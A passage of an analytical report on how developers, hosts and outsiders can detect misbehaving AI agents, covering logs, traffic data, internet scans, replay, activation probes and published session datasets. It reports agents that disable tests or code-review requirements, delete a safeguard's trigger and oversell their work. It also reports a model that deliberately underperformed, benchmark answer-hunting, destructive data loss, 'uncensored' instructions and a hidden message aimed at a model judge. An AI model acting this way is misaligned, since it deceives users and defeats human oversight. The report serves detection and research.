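In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings to be low. It had previously called the risk "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues that when its own staff use the models, its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment. These safeguards include automated searches of past sessions and classifiers that can block actions. Anthropic considers such harm less likely to arise when customers use the models, but it is less confident that its safeguards would prevent it.

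METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agrees that the risk was low. METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

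According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi highlights another disclosed case, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. A later search can find misbehavior in such sessions only if the company kept a record of them.

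METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, did not test the monitors or search transcripts themselves, and they may not have assessed the monitoring that Anthropic added after the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted parts of the review, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

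METR has since gained much more access. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR's researchers will be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. For the investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also agreed to let employees share confidential information and to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR could look for cases that Anthropic's own scans had missed.

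### Why storage is not detection

At least four of the six cases in the table went undiscovered for more than 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI could still find them because they had kept records of their own training and tests. If the January incident had happened in an ordinary customer's session, the transcript would probably have been deleted by August under the usual 30-day storage limit.

Long retention also made it possible to notify people who didn't know that an agent had affected them. OpenAI could trace its agents' activity to particular websites and contact the owners months later. An operator with local transcripts could do the same, but only for incidents on its own machines.

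Even with the records in one place, someone had to decide to search them and know where to look. OpenAI began its broad review only after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had held the transcript of the January attack for about seven months when its staff found it while collecting files for METR.

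## What operators and outsiders can see of open-weight agents

Anthropic and OpenAI could search for old incidents because the sessions had run on their own systems. No company has a comparable archive of sessions for a model that thousands of operators run separately, though hosting companies and developers handle some of the transcripts. Operators who run a model themselves can examine it in ways that a provider's customers cannot. Researchers have tried to measure the use of open-weight models from outside by counting downloads, analyzing traffic through routing services and scanning the internet for exposed machines.

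### Download counts

Hugging Face is the main site for publishing open weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) compiles the site's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

Most model downloads have little to do with agents. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads where the size is known, and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer report. Very small models are often used for search, tagging and document processing (Hugging Face, 2026). The largest Chinese open models of each month from January to July 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, so some of the strongest open-weight agents make up a very small share of downloads.

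Download counts can understate or overstate how much a model is used. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model adoption, explains that a large deployment can count as one download if the company keeps using its own stored copy. Automated software tests and bots inflate the counts by repeatedly fetching the same files, particularly for small models. Even so, the report found that download counts correlate strongly with usage data from other sources, so they are a reasonable guide to which models are popular.

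Operator reports and download counts can't show how often a model misbehaves, because nobody can convert downloads into the number of agent sessions, which is N in the detection formula. Suppose three operators report that the same model deleted files, and the model has five million downloads. Those downloads could correspond to a hundred thousand agent sessions or ten billion, and the rate of deletions would be 100,000 times higher in the first case than in the second.

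Hugging Face's records are more useful for working out how far a known fault could have spread, because many publishers name the model they started from. In March 2026, the site listed more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. By December it listed over 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). A developer that found a fault in a Qwen model could use these listings to contact the publishers of derived versions, but not companies that keep their versions private.

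### Traffic through routing services

Routing services such as OpenRouter pass requests on to hosting companies, so they can directly count the requests and tokens in real use. OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz produced the largest public study of such traffic, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). It analyzed over 100 trillion tokens from about two years of requests. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens.

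Both the traffic and the open-weight share have since grown. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. That is about twice as many as the whole study covered. Open-weight models processed 56% of tokens on another routing service, Vercel's AI Gateway, in August 2026, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

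For each request, Aubakirova's team had the time, the model, the company that ran it, the number of tokens, the speed, and whether the customer had canceled, but not the prompt or the answer. The data also showed whether the model had ended its turn by calling a tool, and the team found that a growing share of tokens came from such requests. This is good evidence that people increasingly use models as agents, but the data did not include the commands those agents issued.

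For the programmer with the faulty invoices, the records would show a series of requests that ended in tool calls, followed by one that ended in a message. An honest repair would produce the same pattern. Such records could still reveal unusually timed activity, as in the espionage campaign in which attackers sent Claude several operations per second, or an agent stuck in a loop.

OpenRouter's software sorted about 0.25% of prompts by topic, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. It read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, or roughly 250 tokens of English. Programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, so the software read about 1% of a typical one, and in an agent session that part is likely to be standing instructions. It would have labeled the invoice session "programming".

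Even a classifier that processed whole requests and assessed the agent's conduct would seldom find a rare behavior in a sample this small. If ten requests in OpenRouter's traffic each ordered a deletion, a random 0.25% sample would have about a 2.5% chance of including any of them. Nobody could reanalyze the sampled requests later with better criteria either, because the software processed the text in memory and kept only counts.

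Routing data can also mislead about trends because it leaves out local use. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on OpenRouter, but people often run models of this size themselves, so total use of these models could have been growing, as Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, makes the same criticism of the study.

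### Scanning the internet for exposed models

Some locally run models are visible from outside because their operators have connected them to the public internet. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts requests only from the same machine unless the operator changes a setting. For *Silent Brothers*, published in early 2026, the security research group SentinelLABS worked with Censys, an internet-scanning company, to look for machines where somebody had changed that setting.

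Over 293 days, researchers found 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Many were visible only briefly. About 23,000 hosts (13%) were each observed more than 100 times, and they accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations. The researchers also recorded what each host reported about its models.

| What the researchers observed | Share of hosts |
|---|---|
| Reported that a model could call tools | Over 48% |
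| Used one particular compressed 4-bit format | 48% |
| Had a model designed to reason step by step | 26% |
| Had a model that could process images | 22% |
| Appeared in only one observation | 36% |

SentinelLABS treats tool calling as the most serious risk, since a stranger who reaches an unprotected agent might be able to use its tools. But the 48% figure measures what the models can do, and a model can support tool calls without being connected to a shell or a database. The researchers did not observe agents at work, so their data can't show how many of the 175,108 hosts ran agents or how many of those agents misbehaved.

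The scan did reveal some of the operators' intentions, since at least 201 hosts had standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to ignore safety limits. The number is probably higher, because the researchers could read only the instructions that hosts returned on request. These instructions make misuse easier, but they don't show what the model did.

The sample also includes only machines whose operators exposed them, by choice or by mistake, so it misses companies that keep their models behind a firewall. Those companies may well run the agents with access to the most valuable files. When a scan finds something alarming, there may be nobody to notify, since the researchers could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method.

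### Hosting companies as observers

Hosting companies can see their customers' sessions much as OpenAI and Anthropic can, and some have enough traffic to find very rare behavior. Fireworks, for example, announced that it handles 40 trillion tokens a day. According to *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026), that figure covers only models that its customers have customized. Lambert expects the company's daily total to be well above 100 trillion.

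If an agent session used a million tokens on average, 40 trillion tokens a day would be 40 million sessions. The host would then handle the 3.75 million sessions needed to find the file deletions in the earlier example in less than three hours. Detection would be harder in practice, because much of the traffic doesn't come from agents and the customized models differ from one another. A fault specific to one customer's model would occur only in that customer's sessions. But a fault in a popular base model could appear across many customers, and the host is well placed to notice the connection.

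Outsiders can see little of what open-weight agents do. The public figures Lambert collects from the hosting companies Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI are token volumes, and he has not seen Amazon or Microsoft separate open models from closed ones in their cloud figures. He calls the available measurements of adoption "incredibly imprecise", and they cover only how much people use the models.

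A host can later search only what it has stored under each customer's terms, so consent can limit a search even when the traffic passes through one company. At OpenRouter, for example, customers who decline the discount for sharing data can keep their prompts out of the company's analytics altogether. These customers may include the businesses with the most sensitive work.

Routing can also split a session between hosts. Since November 16, 2026, Hugging Face has sent its customers' requests to language models through OpenRouter, which chooses among more than 80 hosting companies for each request (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*). One host could therefore process the request in which an agent learns that the disk is full, and another could process the next request, which contains the result of the deletion. Because harnesses usually resend the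 history, the second host would probably see most of the session, but the first would have no sign that anything had gone wrong. OpenRouter passes on both requests, so it could see more of the session than either host if its terms with the customer allowed it to look.

If a host does find a fault, operators elsewhere will benefit only if it informs the developer or publishes the finding.

### The developer's own service as a sample

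A developer that sells access to its own open-weight model, as Moonshot does, could use its customers' sessions as a sample of what happens when others run the model. The sample's usefulness depends on what the developer's terms let it store and read, whether it publishes the results, and how closely its customers' use resembles use elsewhere.

Finding a fault this way would be more informative than finding none. Suppose the developer discovers that its model deletes large directories when disk space runs low. Anyone with a copy can recreate that situation and check whether the copy does the same. But if the developer finds no deletions, that only puts an upper bound on how often they happen with its own version and customers. A copy running under different conditions could delete directories much more often.

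One such condition is compression, which stores each parameter in fewer bits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. Of the number formats that SentinelLABS recorded, 72% were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. Compression changes the model's calculations slightly, which can matter when the model is almost equally likely to take either of two actions. Many operators also train their copies further. A company that trains a model to finish tasks without asking questions might make it less likely to stop before doing something destructive, and the original developer would not see the sessions where this happened.

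Operators may also be running an older model than the developer's current customers use. The three most common families in the scan were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, although Alibaba had released the newer Qwen3 models by July 2025. Evidence from a developer's service covers the versions its customers choose at the time.

Local users can also give agents different work than customers of a developer's service do. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed on OpenRouter, and programming made up 15% to 20%. For Chinese open-weight models, role-play was about 33%, and programming and technology together were 39%. If a developer's customers mostly write software while local users mostly run customer-service agents, finding no misbehavior in the customers' transcripts is weak evidence about how the local users' agents behave.

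### Complete logs and an unchanged model

An operator who runs the model locally has only a small part of the evidence but can study it closely. In *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs*, Provos (2026) argues that companies should keep a fixed version of a model under their own control and save everything it produces. His open-source program IronCurtain runs agents on the user's machine and can record the full request and response for every model call, including the full written reasoning if the model is open-weight.

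Provos wants companies to save these records partly to train cheaper models on them. This use gives operators a commercial reason to keep transcripts that could later help explain a failure. However, IronCurtain records only if someone turns recording on, and Provos is promoting a tool he built.

Provos also gives an example of why a fixed version matters. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Fable 5 would deliberately work less well on requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. The company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and within days it replaced the hidden measure with a visible switch to another model. He points out that a customer who received poor work could not have told whether the cause was the prompt, a bug in their own code, chance or the hidden measure. Later that month, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for all customers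 after a US export order, so no customer could have rerun an old session on it while it was unavailable.

An operator with the weights can replay a session at any time, using the method Anthropic applied to its own incidents. In the case of the agent that skipped the refund test, the operator could give the same model the transcript up to the point where the failed test appeared and ask for the next action. The transcript contains everything the model had read, so the operator would not need to restore the project's files or carry out the action. The operator would repeat this 200 times because the model chooses its words partly at random.

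Suppose the model disables the test in 60 of the 200 attempts, or 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points at 95% confidence. The original failure was therefore not a rare event. The operator then adds an instruction not to change tests without permission and runs another 200 attempts. If the model now disables the test in only four of them, the instruction clearly helps. An operator could test a corrected version of the model in the same way before switching to it.

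The comparison works only if the operator has kept, among other things, the exact weights file, the harness's standing instructions, and the settings that control randomness. The exact file matters because a compressed copy can behave differently. Customers of closed models can also resend an old conversation if the same version is still available, but they may lack the original reasoning.

Replay measures how often the model misbehaves in a particular situation. The overall rate also depends on how often that situation arises:

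overall rate = (share of sessions in which the situation arises) × (chance of misbehavior when it does)

If a test fails in this misleading way in one session in 10,000, and the agent disables it 30% of the time, the agent disables such a test in 3 of every 100,000 sessions. The operator can estimate the 30% figure in an afternoon. Estimating how often the test fails this way requires records of ordinary work, and an operator with 1,000 sessions has too few.

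### Reading a model's internal activity

An operator who has the weights can also inspect the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to make predictions from these numbers. A probe might detect a sign of misbehavior before the agent acts, or one that never appears in the agent's written reasoning.

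*Beyond the Black Box: Interpretability of Agentic AI Tool Use* tested this on two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers took examples of multi-step tool use from a dataset published by the chip company NVIDIA and recorded the models' activations just before each tool call. One set of probes predicted whether the call was necessary, and another predicted how risky it was. On examples that the researchers had held back from training, the probes had these accuracies:

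| Model | Whether the call was necessary | How risky the call was |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.3% | 90.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 88.5% |

The researchers also found that a probe applying a simple linear formula directly to the model's internal state was more accurate than one using features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. The autoencoder features most closely linked to risk and tool use concerned password changes, logging in, account permissions and security settings.

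These results show that activations contain usable information about an upcoming tool call, but not that a probe would catch misbehavior. Changing a password is risky, but it may be what the user asked for. Editing a test file is an ordinary step in programming, so a probe for risk might miss the edit that hid the failed refund test. To catch that edit, an operator would need to collect examples of agents concealing failures and train a probe on them.

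The probes may also have learned partly from cues in the text. If an agent has just read a page about resetting passwords, a judge that reads the transcript could guess that the next call will be sensitive. The study doesn't show whether probes find failures that such a judge would miss. UK AI Security Institute research on models that deliberately underperform suggests they might, because probes did well on tasks where a text-only monitor became less accurate as difficulty rose. But the probes also got worse in later experiments with larger models and harder tasks.

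An accuracy of 90% would also be too low for routine use. If a probe wrongly flagged 10% of harmless steps, it would raise nearly three false alarms in a typical 28-step software repair. An operator could raise the alarm threshold, but the probe would then miss more real cases. Alternatively, the operator could use the probe only to choose which steps another judge should read.

Open weights let an operator who has kept the transcript and the exact model run the text through it again, recompute the activations, and apply a probe invented after the session ran. Customers of closed models can't do this, but providers can inspect activations too. OpenAI's monitoring already includes classifiers that read internal activity at every token the model generates. Operators who rent an open-weight model from a host may receive only text, which leaves them in much the same position as customers of a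 closed model.

### The limits of one operator's evidence

These methods are most useful once an operator knows that something has gone wrong. Someone who discovers a deleted directory can replay the transcript and knows what behavior to look for, but a programmer who believes an agent's false report that all tests passed has no reason to investigate. The operator could have a model judge read every session, but would then face the usual false alarms and have few sessions from which to learn what the judge should look for.

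The work also takes skill. Sending the same request 200 times is easy, but training a probe requires labeled examples, access to activations and enough knowledge of statistics to tell a real signal from a coincidence. A large company could assign engineers to this, but many of the people running the machines in SentinelLABS's scan probably could not, since a third of the hosts were on home or telecom networks and many ran only intermittently.

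One of the ten operators whose agents deleted files could learn more by replaying the transcript than by counting sessions. The operator could remove the message about low disk space and rerun the next step. If the model no longer deleted directories, the operator would have identified the cause. But operators with no deletion to replay would not benefit unless someone told them about the problem. Otherwise, they might learn of it only when their own disks filled up.

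## Agent sessions that users chose to publish

An operator whose agent deletes a directory could warn others by publishing the transcript. Many software developers already publish their sessions, often alongside open-source code. A study of 20,574 of these sessions is about a twentieth the size of Anthropic's study of Claude Code, but its researchers could read the conversations instead of descriptions of conversation clusters.

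### The 20,574-session study

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined sessions from two sources. One was SpecStory, a program that exports a developer's conversations with a coding agent as text files. Some developers include these files in their public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The team searched GitHub for the files and collected 14,789 sessions, dated September 2024 to April 2026, from 1,441 repositories (project folders). Most of the sessions took place in code editors.

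The other 5,785 sessions, from 198 repositories, came from a public collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. The developers had opted in to public logging through Entire.io's tool, which records agents that work in a terminal and links each session to the resulting code changes.

Tang's team looked for what it calls misalignment, a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. This includes honest mistakes, such as faulty code, but excludes misbehavior that the developer never mentions.

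OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, since an objection in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third. For each breakdown, it wrote a record with a description and numbered quotations from the conversation. The researchers read 100 of these records and found two common errors: GPT-5.4 sometimes criticized the agent when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction, and it made claims the log could not support, for example that an agent had never carried out a task. They therefore had GPT-5.4 check every record against its quotations, which left 16,118 of 29,896 records (54%).

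Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them to be real breakdowns. Annotators also checked 30 sessions for missed cases and rated each from 0 to 2, where 2 meant GPT-5.4 had caught everything. The average was 1.77. To fit long sessions into the model's input, the team had cut the middle out of long agent turns. When the team reran 30 sessions without these cuts, the two sets of breakdowns overlapped by 82%.

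### What developers complained about

The 16,118 episodes fall into seven main kinds. Their shares add up to more than 100% because one episode can belong to several.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Added extra checks to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when asked for pages |
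| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | Declared ten of ten tasks complete just before the feature failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the project's own files |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed a slide's format when asked why it looked that way |
| Issued commands incorrectly | 2.9% | Used syntax that the user's shell does not accept |

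In 90.5% of episodes, the agent wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no damage to the project or other systems. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, about one for every 1,900 sessions, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, a developer asked for help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes to the login system destroyed existing users' data. In another, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved there.

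The 11 cases are only a rough count, because GPT-5.4 matched the experts' severity ratings in 64% of test cases. The low share of lasting damage depends on developers paying attention. Few episodes had a visible resolution, but in 91% of those that did, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues warn that this supervision will be harder to maintain as agents take on longer tasks alone. Some results are already worse in terminal sessions, where developers tend to delegate more. Agents there broke explicit instructions in 49% of episodes, compared with 32% in code editors, and the damage they did reached outside services more often (7.8% of damaging episodes, compared with 1.6%).

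Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Better agents may explain part of the decline, but terminal sessions, which have fewer episodes per message, also became more common. Over the same period, broken instructions and inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of all episodes. Because the overall rate fell, these larger shares don't establish that either became more frequent. When the team analyzed the two settings separately, the increase in share was statistically significant in both for broken instructions but in neither for inaccurate self-reports.

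Episodes also clustered within repositories. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. The project, the developer's habits or the agent could cause this. Whatever the cause, 1,000 sessions from one repository provide less independent evidence than 1,000 from different repositories.

### Misbehavior that drew no complaint

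The second pass made the results more reliable, but it also discarded evidence that matters in a search for hidden misbehavior. In about 15% of the discarded records, or some 2,060, an agent was faulted for doing something unrequested although the developer showed no sign of minding. Many of these actions may have been harmless or welcome, but the second pass would also have discarded the record of an agent disabling a failing test if the developer never noticed.

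*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows that a model judge can search published sessions without relying on complaints. Transluce, one of the organizations that will assess OpenAI's models, examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own staff's coding agents. It looked for overselling, in which an agent tells the user its work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a test or review without permission.

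Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed instructions that Transluce wrote for each behavior. Transluce tried the instructions on 100 random sessions and revised them after reading the cases that Claude called severe. Whenever Claude called a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best argument that nothing was wrong and then decided whether to overturn the verdict.

The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In one example, a project required a person to approve new code before it entered the main version. The agent switched off the requirement, added its code and switched the requirement back on. The project's software then automatically deployed the unreviewed code. In another, a safeguard blocked an agent from making changes directly, so the agent deleted the safeguard's trigger.

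These instructions would also cover the disabled refund test and the false report that all tests passed, even though the programmer never complained.

Almost half the severe cases of monitor evasion came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user's review rules were unusually detailed and gave the agents more to break. Without those cases, the rate would be closer to 1%. However, the judge probably missed some severe cases, because the researchers told it to call a case severe only on strong evidence and found lies by omission hard to detect. Transluce warns against comparing models, because people used them for different work.

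A few thousand sessions are plenty for behaviors this common. SWE-chat had grown to almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026, but even that many would have less than a 2% chance of including a deletion that happens once per million sessions.

### Who publishes, and with which models

The public sessions provide little information about open-weight models, mainly because many don't record which model was used. SpecStory's exports omit the model, and early ones also omit the agent's name, so the agent is unknown in 44% of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' study. Even a known agent does not always identify the model. Some of the 3,234 sessions labeled Cursor may have used Composer 2, which Anysphere built on one of Moonshot's open-weight models, but the exports would not show it.

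In the part of SWE-chat that Tang's team used, Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses with a recorded model. Open-weight models could have produced at most about 5% of those responses, and other closed models probably account for some of that 5%. The team decided there was too little variety to compare models.

The first release of *SWE-chat*, in April 2026, contained 6,000 sessions, 85% of them from Claude Code. By September, the collection had grown to cover more than 700 repositories and 2 million tool calls, and Claude Code's share had fallen to 69%. Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of all prompts, while Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. A security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when agents had written nearly all of the code, compared with 0.12 when people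 had written all of it. A scanner can detect problems that neither the developer nor the agent mentioned, but it recognizes only known patterns.

These collections come from unusual users, who work on public code, use a new logging tool and are willing to let strangers read their conversations. About 16% of SWE-chat sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The collections include no private company code, and no customer-service agents or other agents that don't write software.

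A more troubling gap is that the logging method may miss failed sessions. Entire.io's tool links sessions to saved code changes, so if a developer throws away everything the agent did, the session may never become public. Developers are especially likely to do this when an agent wrecks a project. Baumann's team calculated that its average success rating of 73 out of 100 would fall to 51 if 30% of all sessions had been abandoned and left out of the data, and each would have scored zero.

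### Logs from benchmark runs

Researchers who run their own tests know which model they used. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. They published the logs of all 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 in total. Two of the models, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, have open weights. The project's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, now lists 26,597 runs.

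Kapoor's team found behavior in the logs that the scores did not show. They had a model judge read 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks, then checked a sample of its flags by hand. In eight cases, agents doing web research had found the test's answers online. Other agents had hard-coded plausible values into their programs so that the automated checks would pass. In a talk on the project, team member Kirgis (2025) described a case involving DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model. The model was supposed to reproduce a paper's results but could not process one of the files, so it answered with a value it had hard-coded.

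Scores also may not show how badly an agent failed. An agent that declines to answer gets zero, and so does one that leaks a user's credit card details while trying to answer. The team found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would be serious with a real customer.

Reading logs also revealed that an agent supplied with the airline customer-service benchmark had some of the test questions among its worked examples. The team had already paid for the runs when it discovered this, and it discarded the results.

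With benchmark logs, unlike conversations from GitHub, researchers know the number of runs and usually the right answer, and they can give several models the same task. They can therefore compare how often DeepSeek V3 and a closed model take a particular shortcut. But a benchmark contains only situations that its designers thought of. If no task fills a disk that holds the only copy of an experiment, the logs can't show how often an agent would delete that copy. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test.

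Benchmark logs go out of date quickly too. Princeton's team has paused adding new models, while people have already published sessions from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Other open-weight logs come from invented tasks. *agentbake-traces*, for example, contains about 4,900 files from agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The same model judged the results, so it may have missed the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

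### Tools for publishing sessions

Publishing a session has become easy. In April 2026, Hugging Face announced in *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) that users could upload session files from Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent Pi without converting them. The site recognizes the files and displays each message and tool call in order. Developers of other harnesses can use a simple format that the site also displays. According to Hugging Face's *Agent Traces*, the easiest way to upload sessions is to ask the agent.

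By mid-June, Hugging Face hosted about 1.06 million datasets of all kinds and had a filter for those containing agent sessions. The number of datasets is a poor measure of how much evidence they contain, since each may hold one session or several thousand. Some volunteers donate sessions one at a time to Trace Commons, a nonprofit whose activity page listed individual Claude Code sessions in June.

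Most of these tools' developers have goals other than recording misbehavior. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* argues that a few companies hold most of the data needed to train coding agents, and that a shared collection would give others a chance. Pi's developers ask users to share open-source sessions because real tasks, failures and fixes help improve agents. The makers of Traces, a sharing service, link sessions to proposed code changes so colleagues can see how someone approached a problem. DataClaw, which publishes a user's whole conversation history with one command, began as a protest. Its project page, *peteromallet/dataclaw*, calls it performance art and objects to Anthropic's efforts to stop others from training on its models' outputs.

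These motives affect which models appear. Someone who wants training data will usually prefer sessions from the strongest models, and most of those are closed. In mid-June, the top dataset on Hugging Face's trending list was "Fable-5-traces", named after one of Anthropic's models. genlabs' *OpenTraces* is tagged "claude" and "distillation", which means training one model on another's outputs. A search for faults in open-weight agents would most need sessions from ordinary compressed models running on office computers, but those are less attractive as training data.

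*SWE-Together* (2026), a test of how coding agents work with users, consists entirely of tasks built from sessions that developers released, including some from DataClaw and SWE-chat. Researchers have also used SWE-chat as a sample of ordinary work for calibrating agent monitors. A session donated for training can therefore help with detection later, if it contains the right information.

### Secrets, other people's data and licenses

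An agent's transcript can contain almost anything the agent has read. Hugging Face warns that session files may include passwords, private code, screenshots and personal data, and advises users to review them before publishing. A developer who chooses to publish a session may also expose information about people who haven't agreed to it, such as customers named in a test invoice.

Publishing tools try to remove personal details and secrets from transcripts in several ways. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues used one program to find names, email addresses and phone numbers in prompts and responses, and another to find passwords and access keys. Pi's sharing tool adds a review by a language model and uploads only sessions that pass. Trace Commons removes file paths, usernames and secrets on the donor's own machine, then shows the donor what is left. With *pi-share-redacted-gist*, the user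 normally reviews the transcript and confirms it is fit to publish, but can skip both steps by adding two options to the command.

None of these methods will catch everything. A program that searches for access keys will not recognize an unreleased product plan, and a tired developer may approve a transcript of 300 tool calls without reading it.

Removing too much text can also remove evidence of misbehavior. Suppose an agent deletes a folder outside the project it was working on. If the tool blanks out every file path, a reader can see that the agent deleted something but not that the folder was outside the project. Replacing each path with a consistent label, such as "folder A, outside the project", would hide the folder's name and keep the evidence. The same approach works for a password that an agent sent to the wrong place.

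Licenses also limit what researchers can share. SWE-chat includes only repositories whose licenses allow redistribution, and Trace Commons accepts only sessions from public, openly licensed projects. Tang and colleagues released their labels for every episode but included quotations only from projects with permissive licenses, and they did not republish the conversations. Anyone who wants to recheck the other episodes has to collect the original files again, which some developers may have deleted.

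A license from the developer may not cover everything in a transcript, since the agent may have copied a colleague's code or a web page into it. Banks and hospitals usually can't publish their sessions, so they could contribute only through methods that pool findings privately.

### Planted and edited transcripts

Session files are ordinary text that their owners can edit. A company could invent a session in which a rival's model destroys a customer's data. A developer might delete an instruction that caused a failure because it was embarrassing. A forger could also hide a message in a transcript telling the model judge to report nothing. Tang's team confirmed that 200 records quoted their sessions accurately, but this tested whether GPT-5.4 had copied the text correctly, not whether the sessions were genuine.

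Sessions are harder to fake when they are linked to code. Baumann and colleagues replayed each session's file edits and compared the result with the code the developer saved, to measure how much of the agents' work survived. The same comparison could reveal a transcript whose edits don't fit the project's history. It would not reveal a forged transcript if someone had also forged the history, or a false claim about a command that didn't change the code.

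If the transcript names an open-weight model, a researcher can also check the replies by running the transcript through that model and calculating how likely it was to produce each word. A reply written by hand will probably contain several words that the model would almost never have produced at that point. The check requires the same weights and all the text that came before the reply. It cannot show whether the tool results are real, because the model did not write them.

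Replaying the session can help too. If the model often repeats the alleged misbehavior, it has that fault even if the published transcript is false. A very rare action might not recur, so failing to reproduce it doesn't show that the transcript is false.

### What a shared session should include

The table lists the minimum information that would make a published session useful for detecting misbehavior.

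| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model, including its version, compression and any further training | Others can group sessions by model and rerun them |
| The harness, its standing instructions, and the agent's tools and permissions | The cause may lie outside the model |
| Every message, tool call and result in order, with times and any written reasoning | A judge can compare what the agent did with what it reported |
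| A mark wherever someone removed or shortened text | Readers won't mistake a gap for something the agent failed to do |
| The state of the project before and after | Some effects never appear in the transcript |
| What went wrong, if anything, and when somebody noticed | Harm may emerge days after the session ends |
| Why the user chose this session, and how many others they ran | Without this, nobody can estimate a rate |
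| A license that permits copying and analysis | Others can check the findings |

The model's name alone is not enough to identify the weights used. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without changing its name, and that routing services could supply differently compressed versions under the same name. An operator running a downloaded model can identify the exact version by publishing a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

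The state of the project matters because the conversation alone often doesn't show why an agent failed. In 27% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause from the log. For open-source work, the commit IDs from before and after the session would often be enough to let others inspect the files.

Existing formats hold much of the transcript. Hugging Face's *Session Traces Format* starts with a line that identifies the session and harness, followed by the messages. Exports from Traces also separate out tool calls and written reasoning. But software can't determine from a session file why its owner published it. A developer who uploads the only failure from 500 sessions may produce the same file as one who uploads a failure from their only session. Unless the developers explain their choice, a researcher can't tell whether the failure rate was 0.2%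 or 100%.

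## Public complaints and traces left on other people's websites

Many people who would never publish a whole session will post a screenshot of an agent going wrong. Agents also leave messages and edits on websites that neither their operator nor their developer owns. Outsiders can search for both kinds of evidence without access to anyone's transcripts, whether the model's weights are open or closed.

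### Complaints on X

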